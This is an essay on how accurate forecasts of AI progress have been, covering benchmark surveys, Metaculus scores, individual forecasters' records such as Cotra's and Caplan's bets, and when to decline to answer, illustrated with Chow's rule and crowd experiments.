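The better forecasts came from people who knew about a large jump that had just happened. Steinhardt knew about Minerva, and two-thirds of the people on the 2025 survey's leaderboard had seen o3. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, by contrast, initially overlooked Minerva, and in the first round they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024. It passed that level by June 2023, a year early. The 2025 FrontierMath forecasts come closest to a controlled comparison, because people from the same audience answered the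 same question a few weeks apart. The median moved by about 40 points.

Nobody knows when the next jump will come, so a forecaster can't choose to bet just after one jump and just before a quiet period. Some of the improvement since 2022 may therefore be lucky timing, and some probably reflects learning. By late 2024, people who followed the subject had seen forecasters underestimate benchmark progress several times, and one participant in the 2022 tournament had already taken Steinhardt's first contest as a warning. A less convincing explanation is that the 2025 respondents did well because they were enthusiasts in a year of fast progress, since those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner.

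More recent forecasts from a different group suggest that the problem persists. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and superforecasters. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from November and December 2025, in which panelists predicted the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median expert's 2030 forecast about five years early. Because the question counts the best score, the 2026 result will be at least 33%.

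However, the benchmark set used to test GPT-5.2 had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, and three different problems between them. The experts were therefore off by about three problems, a smaller error than a five-year miss suggests.

A question from spring 2026 is still open but has gone the same way so far. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the panel predicted the length of the longest tasks that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3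 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts could still prove accurate, but only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

A bettor can reasonably use a recent benchmark trend to forecast a few months or a year ahead, but should leave a wide margin. Forecasts of the four percentage scores in the 2025 survey were off by about 10 points on average and by 20 at most. Someone who expects a score of 70% therefore has little basis for betting heavily that it will stay below 80%.

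### Are yes-or-no forecasts better than chance?

Metaculus has the largest public collection of resolved AI questions, and people have disagreed about what it shows. In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported a Brier score of 0.237 for the site's AI category, compared with 0.126 for all subjects. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the post described the AI forecasts as close to random.

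In a reply published on 30 May, Metaculus (2023) pointed out that the category contained only some of the site's AI questions. Across all 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions, the community's score was 0.207. Metaculus's own forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

As part of the reply, Metaculus ran a simulation and found that even if the community's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, bad luck would give the community a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A score of 0.207 is therefore consistent with good calibration, but calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful.

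Suppose a forecaster gives one outcome a 70% chance on each of 64 independent questions and is right 70% of the time. The expected score is 0.21, close to the community's, and the standard error, the typical effect of luck on the average, is about 0.023. By this rough estimate, the community's 0.207 is nearly two standard errors better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so it probably reflects some skill. A forecaster who knew that 36.5% of questions in the smaller category came out "yes", and gave that probability every time, would have scored 0.232. The community is only about one standard error better than that. Many AI questions also depend on the same few developments, so 64 of them provide less evidence than 64 independent ones would.

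In fairness to the community, nobody knew the 36.5% in advance. According to Metaculus, about 70% of questions in its main feed resolve "no", so a forecaster might have started from 30%. Forecasting 30% on every question in the AI category would have scored about 0.236.

Metaculus's scores for AI questions in 2023 also varied with the time left until the answer:

| Time before resolution | Number of AI questions | Community, AI | Metaculus's weighted forecast, AI | Community, all subjects |
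|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

Six months out, the community forecast was hardly better than 50% on AI questions, although it still did well on other subjects. The weighted forecast's apparent improvement at longer distances is almost certainly an effect of the sample. Only questions that stayed open for at least a year can have a score from a year out, so each row covers a different set. The last row contains a single question, for which the community had given about 46% to what happened and the weighted forecast about 92%. With 13 questions at one year and one at three, these figures can't settle how far ahead anyone can forecast.

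The 2023 figures are still the most useful ones for AI alone, even though they predate most current models. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, from 2026, cover 297 questions, but they mix AI with elections, sport, health and a dozen other subjects.

People did better in a study with a very different design. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave participants packets of background evidence and asked them about 100 developments in AI research. They answered 73% of yes-or-no questions and 67% of multiple-choice questions correctly. But many of the developments had already happened. Participants skipped any they recognised, but they still knew roughly how the field had turned out, which real forecasters can't know.

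### Numbers and dates

Metaculus reports a stronger record on questions that ask for a number or a date. Forecasters answer these by spreading their probability over a range, and the score works like a Brier score averaged over every threshold in that range, so lower is better. On 88 AI questions, the community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the range.

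This baseline is easy to beat because the person who writes the question chooses the range, and usually makes it wide enough to include some very unlikely values. Anyone who can rule those out will do better than an even spread. Metaculus did not compare the forecasts with "no change" or a continued trend, the baselines that individuals failed to beat in the 2022 tournament. In the discussion of its analysis, a Metaculus researcher said the community had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst.

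An older set of questions shows how large such errors can be. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 AI questions covering periods from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved clearly by June 2023. Most of the bad forecasts missed by a wide margin. When forecasters expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of their range than anywhere between there and the median. Prieto found no obvious common cause for the worst misses, which makes it less likely that a simple adjustment could correct the crowd's forecasts.

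### Predictions of particular events

Benchmark questions are about how far a number will move, but many people would rather bet on events, such as a merger, a law or a scientific discovery. The longest record of event predictions comes from the *State of AI Report*, an annual review whose publishers make about ten predictions each year and grade them the next. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded since 2018.

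It's hard to judge skill from a hit rate of 48%, because the predictions had no probabilities. Being right half the time would be impressive if most of the predictions looked unlikely when the report came out, but poor if they looked likely. The publishers also grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. They predicted that organisations dedicated to AI alignment would receive more than $100 million, and counted this as a hit because Anthropic, which sells AI models, raised up to $4 billion.

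Five of the 69 predictions were that things would stay roughly as they were, including that self-driving cars would remain largely at the research stage and that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. Four of the five were hits and the other was a partial hit, while the remaining 64 predictions had a hit rate of 45%. Five is a very small number, but "no change" also did well in the 2022 tournament, and most events that people find worth predicting do not happen within a year.

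When the predictions are grouped by the report's own labels, 10 of 18 were hits for research, 7 of 11 for industry, and 5 of 14 for policy and geopolitics combined. The lower rate for policy and geopolitics may be real, but five of those 14 predictions were partial hits, and counting them as hits would remove most of the difference.

### Why distance hurts

Small disagreements about the rate of progress lead to larger disagreements the further ahead people forecast. For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024 but every 196 days since 2019. A forecaster has to decide which rate to extend.

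If a quantity doubles every d days, then after t days it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power t/d. Applying the two rates gives:

| Time ahead | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days | Ratio between the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 17 times | 3.6 times | 4.7 |
| 2 years | about 290 times | 13 times | 22 |

The ratio between the two trends' forecasts doubles about every 163 days. If models can now do one-hour tasks, then under both trends they will still be unable to do three-hour tasks in 90 days. After a year, one trend gives 17 hours and the other less than four, so a forecast of whether models will manage ten-hour tasks by then depends on which trend the forecaster trusts.

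A mistake about the starting value does less harm over long periods than a mistake about the growth rate, which compounds. If the starting value is 20% too high, the forecast is 20% too high after three months and after two years. Forecasters who expected revenue to grow 2.5 times a year when it was growing 4.8 times would be wrong by a factor of 1.9 after one year, and by a factor of 3.7 after two if the growth continued.

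Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. This is one reason benchmark forecasts look better than revenue forecasts. The ceiling also makes some distant questions easy. A forecaster who is unsure whether a score will reach 90% in one year or three can still be confident that it will within ten, if someone keeps running the test.

Extrapolating a trend sometimes works well, especially when the forecaster gives a wide range. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute used the improvement in language models' forecasting accuracy to predict when they would match superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model's Brier score as 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and the models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate the gap would close in about 15 months, so the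 Institute expected the models to catch up in late 2026, with a 95% range of December 2025 to January 2028. *The copier line* describes the Institute's more recent results as more consistent with equality than with a clear lead for AI. On that reading the forecast looks good, although its range of just over two years made it hard to get wrong.

For questions decades away, there are no results yet, and the forecasts are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two large surveys of AI researchers, taken one year apart. Between them, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for full automation of human work moved from 2164 to 2116. Someone betting on a date in the 2040s would be relying on researchers' estimates, which also differ by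 10 to 15 years depending on how the question describes the same achievement.

The tournament provides no evidence that good short-range forecasters are the best people to ask about such questions. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no relationship with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check anyone's calibration.

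### A ranking by record

Only three kinds of question have enough resolved cases to rank, and even that ranking is provisional. The others have too few cases, no probabilities to score, or no outcomes yet.

| Place | Kind of question | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark scores up to about a year ahead, starting from recent results | In 2025 the median beat "no change" on all five benchmarks. Forecasters in 2021 and the expert panel in late 2025 were much too low. |
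| 2 | Mixed yes-or-no questions about AI | Slightly better than 50% over 64 Metaculus questions, with little sign of skill in the community forecast six months or more ahead |
| 3 | AI capabilities two to three years ahead | Superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. |
| Too few to rank | Revenue of AI companies | One question; the outcome was almost twice the forecast |
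| Too few to rank | Public opinion about AI | One question; "no change" was much closer |
| Too few to rank | A company's ratings of its own models' risks | Three questions, all about OpenAI; slightly worse than 50% |
| Cannot be ranked | Particular events, predicted without probabilities | 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, graded by the forecasters |
| No record | The arrival of AI that outperforms people at every task | No resolved forecasts |

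## How can forecasters tell what lies within their competence?

Crowds have forecast benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead, but that doesn't mean any particular person will. Each forecaster also has to work out which questions suit their own knowledge.

In *Warren Buffett's 1996 Shareholder Letter*, Buffett told Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders that people who choose their own shares don't need to be experts on every company, or even on many, but only to be able to judge those within their "circle of competence". He thought the size of the circle mattered little, but that knowing its boundaries was "vital". Pireu (2020), in *There's much to gain by sticking to your circle of competence*, quotes the advice that comes just before this, that most investors would do best to buy a cheap index fund instead of choosing shares.

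Charlie Munger, Buffett's long-time partner, sorted possible investments into three baskets: yes, no, and too tough to understand, better known as the "too hard" pile. Unlike rejecting an investment, putting it in the "too hard" pile implies no opinion about its price. Someone who sees a contract on human-level AI by 2030 trading at 20 cents can likewise decline to say whether that is cheap.

### From companies to AI questions

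Much of this advice carries over. A bettor doesn't need a view on every AI contract. For questions outside the circle of competence, the equivalent of an index fund is the market price or the median of many people's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median was much more accurate than individual forecasts.

Buffett has applied the same rule to insurance, which is more like betting than picking shares is, because a policy usually ends on a fixed date. In *Circle of Competence*, Midgard Finance's collection of his remarks, he says good underwriters accept only the risks they can properly evaluate, and only if they still expect a profit after allowing for unlikely but large losses.

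In his letter for 1999, Buffett placed the long-term economics of fast-changing industries far outside his circle of competence. He was trying to judge what companies would earn over decades. A question about an AI's test score next June requires much less foresight, so a forecaster who follows Buffett's rule need not avoid AI entirely. Staying inside the circle can also mean missing good investments. Pireu's column mentions that Buffett and Munger came to regret not putting money into Google.

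Competence in AI goes out of date faster than competence in, say, soft drinks. In 2024 it was useful to know which laboratories were working hardest on a particular programming test, but that knowledge lost most of its value once the laboratories moved on to other tests. Forecasters therefore need to recheck the limits of their competence every year or so, even if they haven't forgotten anything.

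The biggest difference is that an investor can wait without penalty. Everything Money's *Buffett's Circle of Competence* quotes Warren Buffett's 1997 letter, which compares an investor to a baseball batter waiting for an easy pitch. Unlike the investor, the batter will eventually be out if he lets too many good pitches go by.

A policy adviser may not have that choice. Suppose a minister must decide this spring whether to fund a computing centre that will open in 2029, and asks how capable AI will be by then. If the adviser answers "too hard", the minister will still have to guess, and will probably guess worse. The adviser can instead give a published median or a continued trend, with a wide range, and say plainly that the estimate comes from other people, without having to bet on it. It would also help to say whether the centre makes sense at both ends of the range.

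### Does feeling competent mean anything?

Most people would judge what lies within their competence by asking themselves which subjects they know well. In *Preference and Belief* (1991), Chip Heath and Amos Tversky tested how feeling knowledgeable about a subject affects which bets people choose.

In one experiment, participants answered general-knowledge questions with four options each and stated their confidence in each answer, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. They then chose between betting that their answer was right and betting that they would draw a winning chip from a bag, where the share of winning chips equalled their stated confidence. For example, someone who was 75% sure of an answer could bet on it or on drawing a winning chip from a bag with 75 winning chips in 100.

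The participants judged the two bets equally likely to pay, so they had no financial reason to prefer either. But they tended to bet on their own answers when their confidence was high and on the bag when it was low. In another experiment, Heath and Tversky recruited students who knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse. The students preferred betting on their strong subject to betting on chance, and preferred chance to their weak subject. People even gave up some of their expected winnings to bet on their own judgement.

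Heath and Tversky suggest that credit and blame explain this preference. A person who wins a bet on a familiar subject can take credit for knowing it, while one who loses on an unfamiliar subject looks foolish for having tried. A general dislike of vague odds can't explain the preference, because the odds of being right about an election are much vaguer than the odds of drawing a chip.

The experiments show that feeling knowledgeable can make a bet attractive without making it any more likely to win. They don't show that people who feel knowledgeable are wrong about what they know, because they measured which bets people liked. A bettor can use the same choice as a check. Anyone who puts an AI event at 75%, but would much rather bet on it than on drawing a winning chip from a bag with 75 winners in 100, should ask why. Their real estimate may be higher than 75%, or they may be betting for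 the pleasure of having been right about AI.

Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, claims that when people leave their circle of competence, their confidence falls more slowly than their ability. This is a maxim rather than a finding, but the 2025 AI Digest survey contains an example. Respondents knew less about revenue than about benchmarks, but didn't widen their revenue forecast ranges enough to account for this.

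Professional standing isn't a reliable guide either, since experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate in the tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

### When to trust a practised eye

Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often very good, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had a real chance to learn it, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor sign of whether these conditions hold.

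A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players never know the next card, but the same odds apply in every game and each hand soon ends, so players can become skilled.

| Kind of AI question | Is there a pattern to learn? | How good is the feedback? | How far to trust a practised forecaster's intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Yes, for months at a time, until a new kind of model causes a jump | Clear, and often available within weeks | Somewhat, on tests the forecaster has followed for a while |
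| Product launches | Strong for whether a laboratory will release something, weak for the date of a named product | Clear, usually within months | Somewhat for the general pace, little for a particular date |
| Legislation | Most bills fail, but the fate of any one bill can depend on bargaining between a few people | Clear but slow; a US Congress lasts two years | Little, unless the forecaster has followed many bills in the same legislature |
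| The date of AGI | No earlier cases | None yet, and people may disagree about whether it has arrived | Not at all |

Few people have had much practice, which is a weakness even in the top row. Respondents to the 2025 survey waited a year for ten results, while a weather forecaster who makes one forecast a day gets ten results in ten days. Making short-term forecasts often, such as a monthly guess at the next record, is therefore a better way to learn to forecast benchmarks than making one big forecast each January.

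The conditions apply to intuition, not to every forecasting method. Kahneman and Klein accept that a simple formula can beat people where patterns are weak, because it applies the same small piece of information every time. A newcomer who knows only that most bills fail can still use that base rate to make a respectable forecast about a particular bill, but has no grounds for claiming a feel for which bills will pass.

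In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI. They drew on earlier research showing that experts do better when they face the same task repeatedly, get feedback, and can break the problem into parts. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive have never seen it happen and have had no feedback, so expertise in building AI systems may not help them predict the date.

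The paper's best-known result was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake and reported that Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. We therefore can't use the comparison to judge whether experts predict dates better than other people, but the argument about missing feedback doesn't depend on it.

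Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs hard work with known methods, which they call "grind", from progress that needs a new insight. Grind is easier to predict. A forecaster who understands construction can usefully estimate when a half-built data centre will open, but nobody has comparable knowledge of when a researcher will think of a new way to train models. When an AI question depends on both, the forecaster may be competent to judge only the grind.

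### A forecaster whose skill varied within AI

Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra has published results of her own that show this within AI.

Epoch AI reports that Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. When she scored them a year later, she found she had expected somewhat too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 had caused a jump. She thought her forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were fine and her forecast of public concern about AI was a little high.

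Her revenue forecast was much worse. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of about $17 billion, but by her figures they reached about $30.5 billion. She first suspected that she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised that the misreading couldn't explain the error, because she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth multiple that seemed reasonable to her. That starting figure was outdated, and it lowered other respondents' forecasts too. Applying the same multiple to the corrected figure would have given about $24 billion and removed about half of the error.

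A forecaster can rank high and still miss by this much. The survey's median forecast for revenue was $16 billion, so Cotra was slightly closer than the typical respondent even though the outcome was nearly double her figure. She would still have lost money if she had bet against a price that implied $25 billion.

For 2026 she gave a median of $110 billion, with a 20% chance that revenue would be below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion. This fivefold range is a sensible response to the earlier miss, and few prices would be far enough from such a forecast to justify a bet.

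She also listed ten tasks, two in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each field by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In August, she reviewed the list on the blog Planned Obsolescence. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, where several systems had achieved perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It was a little ahead in playing and designing games, and roughly on track in video and logistics. In logistics, organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far out of reach, and it was unclear whether AI could manage even a child's birthday party. Overall, she estimated that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

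Cotra's errors on technical progress changed direction. In 2025 she was too optimistic about most benchmarks, but her January 2026 forecast of METR's 50% time horizon, a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, already seemed too cautious to her by early March. A forecaster who responded to the 2025 results by lowering every technical estimate would have done worse in 2026. Cotra's scorecard is more useful for identifying where she needs wide ranges than for deciding whether to adjust her forecasts up or down.

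Her marking has limits because the sample was small (ten survey results and ten tasks), she decided for herself which tasks counted as achieved, and she relied heavily on two AI models to find the evidence.

### An experienced bettor in an unfamiliar field

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, has one of the best public betting records of anyone who writes about policy. Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) reports that he made more than 20 public bets over nearly two decades without a loss. When he had won 20 out of 20, Caplan argued on Econlib that a long streak almost certainly shows superior knowledge and judgement.

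The strength of that argument depends on how hard the bets were. If each had been a coin toss, the chance of winning 20 in a row would have been about one in a million. If Caplan had chosen bets that he was 90% likely to win and found people willing to take the other side, the chance would have been about 12%. Finding such bets is also a skill, but it depends on knowing which outcomes are 90% likely. He often bet that things would stay as they were. One bet was that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so he won by a month.

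In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his latest midterm exam in labour economics, and marked its answers at 31 out of 100, a D. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, offered to bet that AI would soon do much better. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, gives the terms:

- By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once.
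- Caplan will mark the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six, and loses $500 otherwise. He paid his $500 in advance.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok or another economist whom both accept. The judge can replace the exam with an earlier one.
- If the judge excludes more than four exams, Barnett gets his money back.

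Caplan accepted the bet mainly because of a base rate. He wrote that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver far too little. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, looked at the direction of change instead. Ten years earlier, AI could rarely produce a coherent answer to an exam question, so he saw a D on the midterm as a sign of rapid progress.

OpenAI released GPT-4 two months after the bet. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave its answers to the same exam 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett ran and marked the exam separately and gave it 66. Both scores were above the 60 needed for an A. Caplan wondered whether the model had seen the exam on his blog, so he tested it on one for a new course, where it had none of his earlier exams to learn from. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and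 Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the best mark in the class.

Caplan had expected much slower progress. He wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of the six exams had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As would be 7 in 64, or 11%. On that view, an even-money bet against Barnett was excellent. After GPT-4's first A, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10% to 15%, which is about right if the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam. A single exam had roughly reversed the odds, which would rarely happen to someone with a well-founded forecast.

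Caplan admitted that base rates had failed him, but did not concede, because he might still win by luck. The bet allows only one attempt at each exam, and GPT-4's marks on the first exam varied between runs. On a true-or-false question about credit markets, it answered "false" in Caplan's run and scored 4 out of 10, but answered "true" in Barnett's and scored 10. The bet still has more than two years to run, but its outcome already looked fairly clear in February 2025, when a page on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, listed Caplan's chance at 7%.

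Caplan's general view of new technologies may yet prove right, since an exam grade is weak evidence of whether AI will be useful at work, as a reader commented on his original post. His mistake was to apply a base rate for the usefulness and hype of new technologies to a question about test scores. He knew as much as anyone about the exams, which he had written and would mark, but the question also depended on how fast language models were improving. His familiarity with the exams may have made him feel that he understood the whole question.

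Barnett's expertise had not kept him from misjudging AI progress either. He and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu had earlier bet that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by 1 January 2026. According to *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett said in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and conceded on 16 March 2023. Besiroglu conceded that December. In a comment on the Manifold page, someone who appears to be one of the two says that his timelines were too long and that he hadn't noticed that past trends already pointed to a loss. Barnett challenged Caplan two months after saying he would probably lose the earlier bet. Having recently recognised that he had underestimated AI progress may have helped him more than his job did.

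Caplan has since made a much larger AI bet, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. He staked $5,000 against $1,000 from Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins if, in any year through 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. World output is closer to Caplan's subject than language models are, and Karnofsky believes his own side of the bet would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. But neither can have practised forecasting the economic effects of advanced AI over 20 years.

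### A self-audit

Before betting on an AI question, a reader can check four things, preferably in writing.

Forecasters can start with their scored record on questions of the same kind. Caplan's wins on politics and economics wouldn't show that he can forecast exam scores, and Cotra's benchmark forecasts wouldn't show that she can forecast revenue. *AI forecasting two years in* explains that Jacob Steinhardt began keeping such a record after underestimating benchmark progress.

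The record must be longer when the forecasts are less bold. Someone who gives the outcome they think likelier a 70% chance each time, and is right 70% of the time, would need about 84 independent questions for their expected Brier score advantage over always saying 50% to be twice the typical effect of luck. Someone who says 90% and is right 90% of the time would need about nine. Most people will have forecast fewer than 84 AI questions and should treat their skill as unproven.

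Forecasters can next compare their record with a continued trend. The comparison is more convincing if they write down what the trend implies before making each forecast, because in hindsight it is easy to choose a trend line that would have failed. Those whose forecasts don't beat the trend should use the trend instead, and bet only if the price is far from what the trend implies.

The reader should also be able to explain why sensible people are trading at 40 cents and what they have overlooked, in terms those people would recognise. Saying that the market doesn't understand AI isn't enough. Barnett, for example, knew that Caplan was relying on a D grade and a low opinion of new technologies, and he could say why neither was much evidence about the next six years.

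Finally, forecasters can state what would change their forecast, and by how much. Before his bet, Caplan could have written, "If any model gets an A before 2025, I will raise Barnett's chance to 85%." Seeing how much depended on one exam might have made him doubt the 11%. The AI Futures Project says its members found it useful to register forecasts for 2025 and compare them with events. Stating what would change a forecast also commits the forecaster to a response before the news arrives.

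Suppose a reader has forecast 30 benchmark scores over two years, missing by 8 points on average, while extrapolating the trend would have missed by 11. She has also made five revenue forecasts, missing by 40% on average, while the trend would have missed by 30%. She now sees two contracts, one on a benchmark and one on a company's revenue, and her probability for each is 15 points above the price. Her record gives her a reason to take her benchmark estimate seriously, so she can go on to explain why the price differs and write down her trigger. She should skip the revenue contract as too hard to forecast. If her employer needs a revenue forecast anyway, she can report the trend with a range wide enough to cover past misses.

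## Does declining to answer improve results?

A reader who bets on the benchmark contract and skips the revenue contract has answered one of two questions. Whether skipping improves her results depends on the penalty for an unanswered question and on whether she skipped the one she would have forecast less accurately.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best policy for a program that sorts inputs such as images into classes and may decline to classify doubtful ones. The same policy works for a person answering yes-or-no questions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for a blank. If the forecaster's chance of being right is r, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − r, while declining has a certain penalty of c. Answering is therefore at least as good as declining when 1 − r ≤ c, or r ≥ 1 − c, which is known as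 Chow's rule.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where c is 0.2. The forecaster answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and otherwise declines. She doesn't need to know whether the chance is 88% or 96%, because she would answer "yes" either way. A bettor does need to know, because a contract priced at 92 cents is worth buying if the chance is 96% but not if it is 88%.

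If c is above 0.5, nobody should decline a yes-or-no question, because the likelier answer is right at least half the time. For a hobbyist on a forecasting website, c may be close to zero, but it is much higher for an adviser whose minister will have to guess if the adviser stays silent.

### Error and coverage

Coverage is the share of the available questions that a forecaster answers. Suppose she has ten yes-or-no questions, and her confidence in her preferred answers is 95%, 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 75%, 65%, 55%, 50% and 50%. If those figures are right, her expected number of errors is the sum of the chances that each answer is wrong, which is 2.5. She would therefore expect to get a quarter of the questions wrong if she answered all ten.

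Suppose the penalty for a blank is 0.3, so the threshold for answering under Chow's rule is 70% confidence. The table shows her results as she drops the questions she is least sure of. In the "uninformative" columns, she states the same confidence on each question as in the other columns, but her real chance of being right is 75% on every question.

| Questions answered | Error rate, informative confidence | Total cost, informative | Error rate, uninformative confidence | Total cost, uninformative |
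|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 19% | 2.1 | 25% | 2.6 |
| 6 | 12% | 1.9 | 25% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 8% | 2.1 | 25% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 5% | 2.5 | 25% | 2.9 |

When confidence is informative, the first two blanks remove the two coin tosses, which account for one of the 2.5 expected errors. Later blanks remove fewer errors. Going from four answers to two prevents only 0.2 errors and adds a penalty of 0.6 for the blanks. The error rate keeps falling, but the combined penalty for errors and blanks is lowest at six answers.

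If a forecaster is no more likely to be right when she feels sure, skipping the questions she is least sure about won't improve her accuracy on the rest. She can't detect this problem from her overall record if her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%. She would have to check whether the answers she felt surest about were right more often than the others.

Requiring high confidence before answering doesn't prevent confident mistakes. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 20% chance of the QuALITY result it later achieved, and under 10% for each of the results on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad. Under Chow's rule, with a penalty of 0.1 for a blank, they would have declined the QuALITY question and wrongly answered "no" to the other three. These are group figures for four outcomes that all happened, so they can't show how often such confident forecasts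 are wrong.

Overconfidence alone does less damage. If events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen 75% of the time, and those she calls 70% likely happen 60% of the time, she has still ranked them correctly and only needs to raise her confidence threshold for answering. She may need a different threshold for each subject. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and reports better results on satellite and other remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. By analogy, someone whose revenue forecasts have been less reliable than her benchmark forecasts should require more confidence before answering a revenue question.

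### Do people leave the right questions blank?

*Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, 2020) describes two experiments that Bennett and three colleagues published in 2018. They recruited people online to answer two-option trivia questions on subjects from sport to climate change. In the first experiment, 83 people saw 100 fairly easy questions and another 83 saw 100 hard ones. Everyone answered 25, five from each block of 20. Some people chose their five, while the researchers picked the others' at random. The second experiment used the easy questions with 118 new people and added a group who could answer as many as they "felt they could answer well".

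The researchers also scored each group as a crowd by taking its majority answer to each of the 100 questions. A tie or an unanswered question counted as half right.

| Group | Answers per person | Average person's accuracy | Majority's accuracy over all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, assigned | 25 | 67% | 73% |
| Easy questions, chosen | 25 | 86% | 82.5% |
| Hard questions, assigned | 25 | 49% | 46% |
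| Hard questions, chosen | 25 | 54% | 58.5% |
| Second experiment, assigned | 25 | 69% | 78.5% |
| Second experiment, chosen | 25 | 84% | 76% |
| Second experiment, free number | 44 on average | 83% | 82% |

Much of the 19-point gain for individuals on the easy questions came from choosing questions that everybody found easy. The number of people who chose a question correlated at −0.90 with its rated difficulty. The crowd figures are a fairer test because they count every question equally, however many people avoided it. The majority did better with choice in both parts of the first experiment, though the evidence from this measure was weak. The average share of people answering each question correctly is a more sensitive measure, and choice raised it from 67% to 79% on the easy questions, with very strong evidence. People also tended to choose questions that they found easier than others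 did, so they were using some private knowledge.

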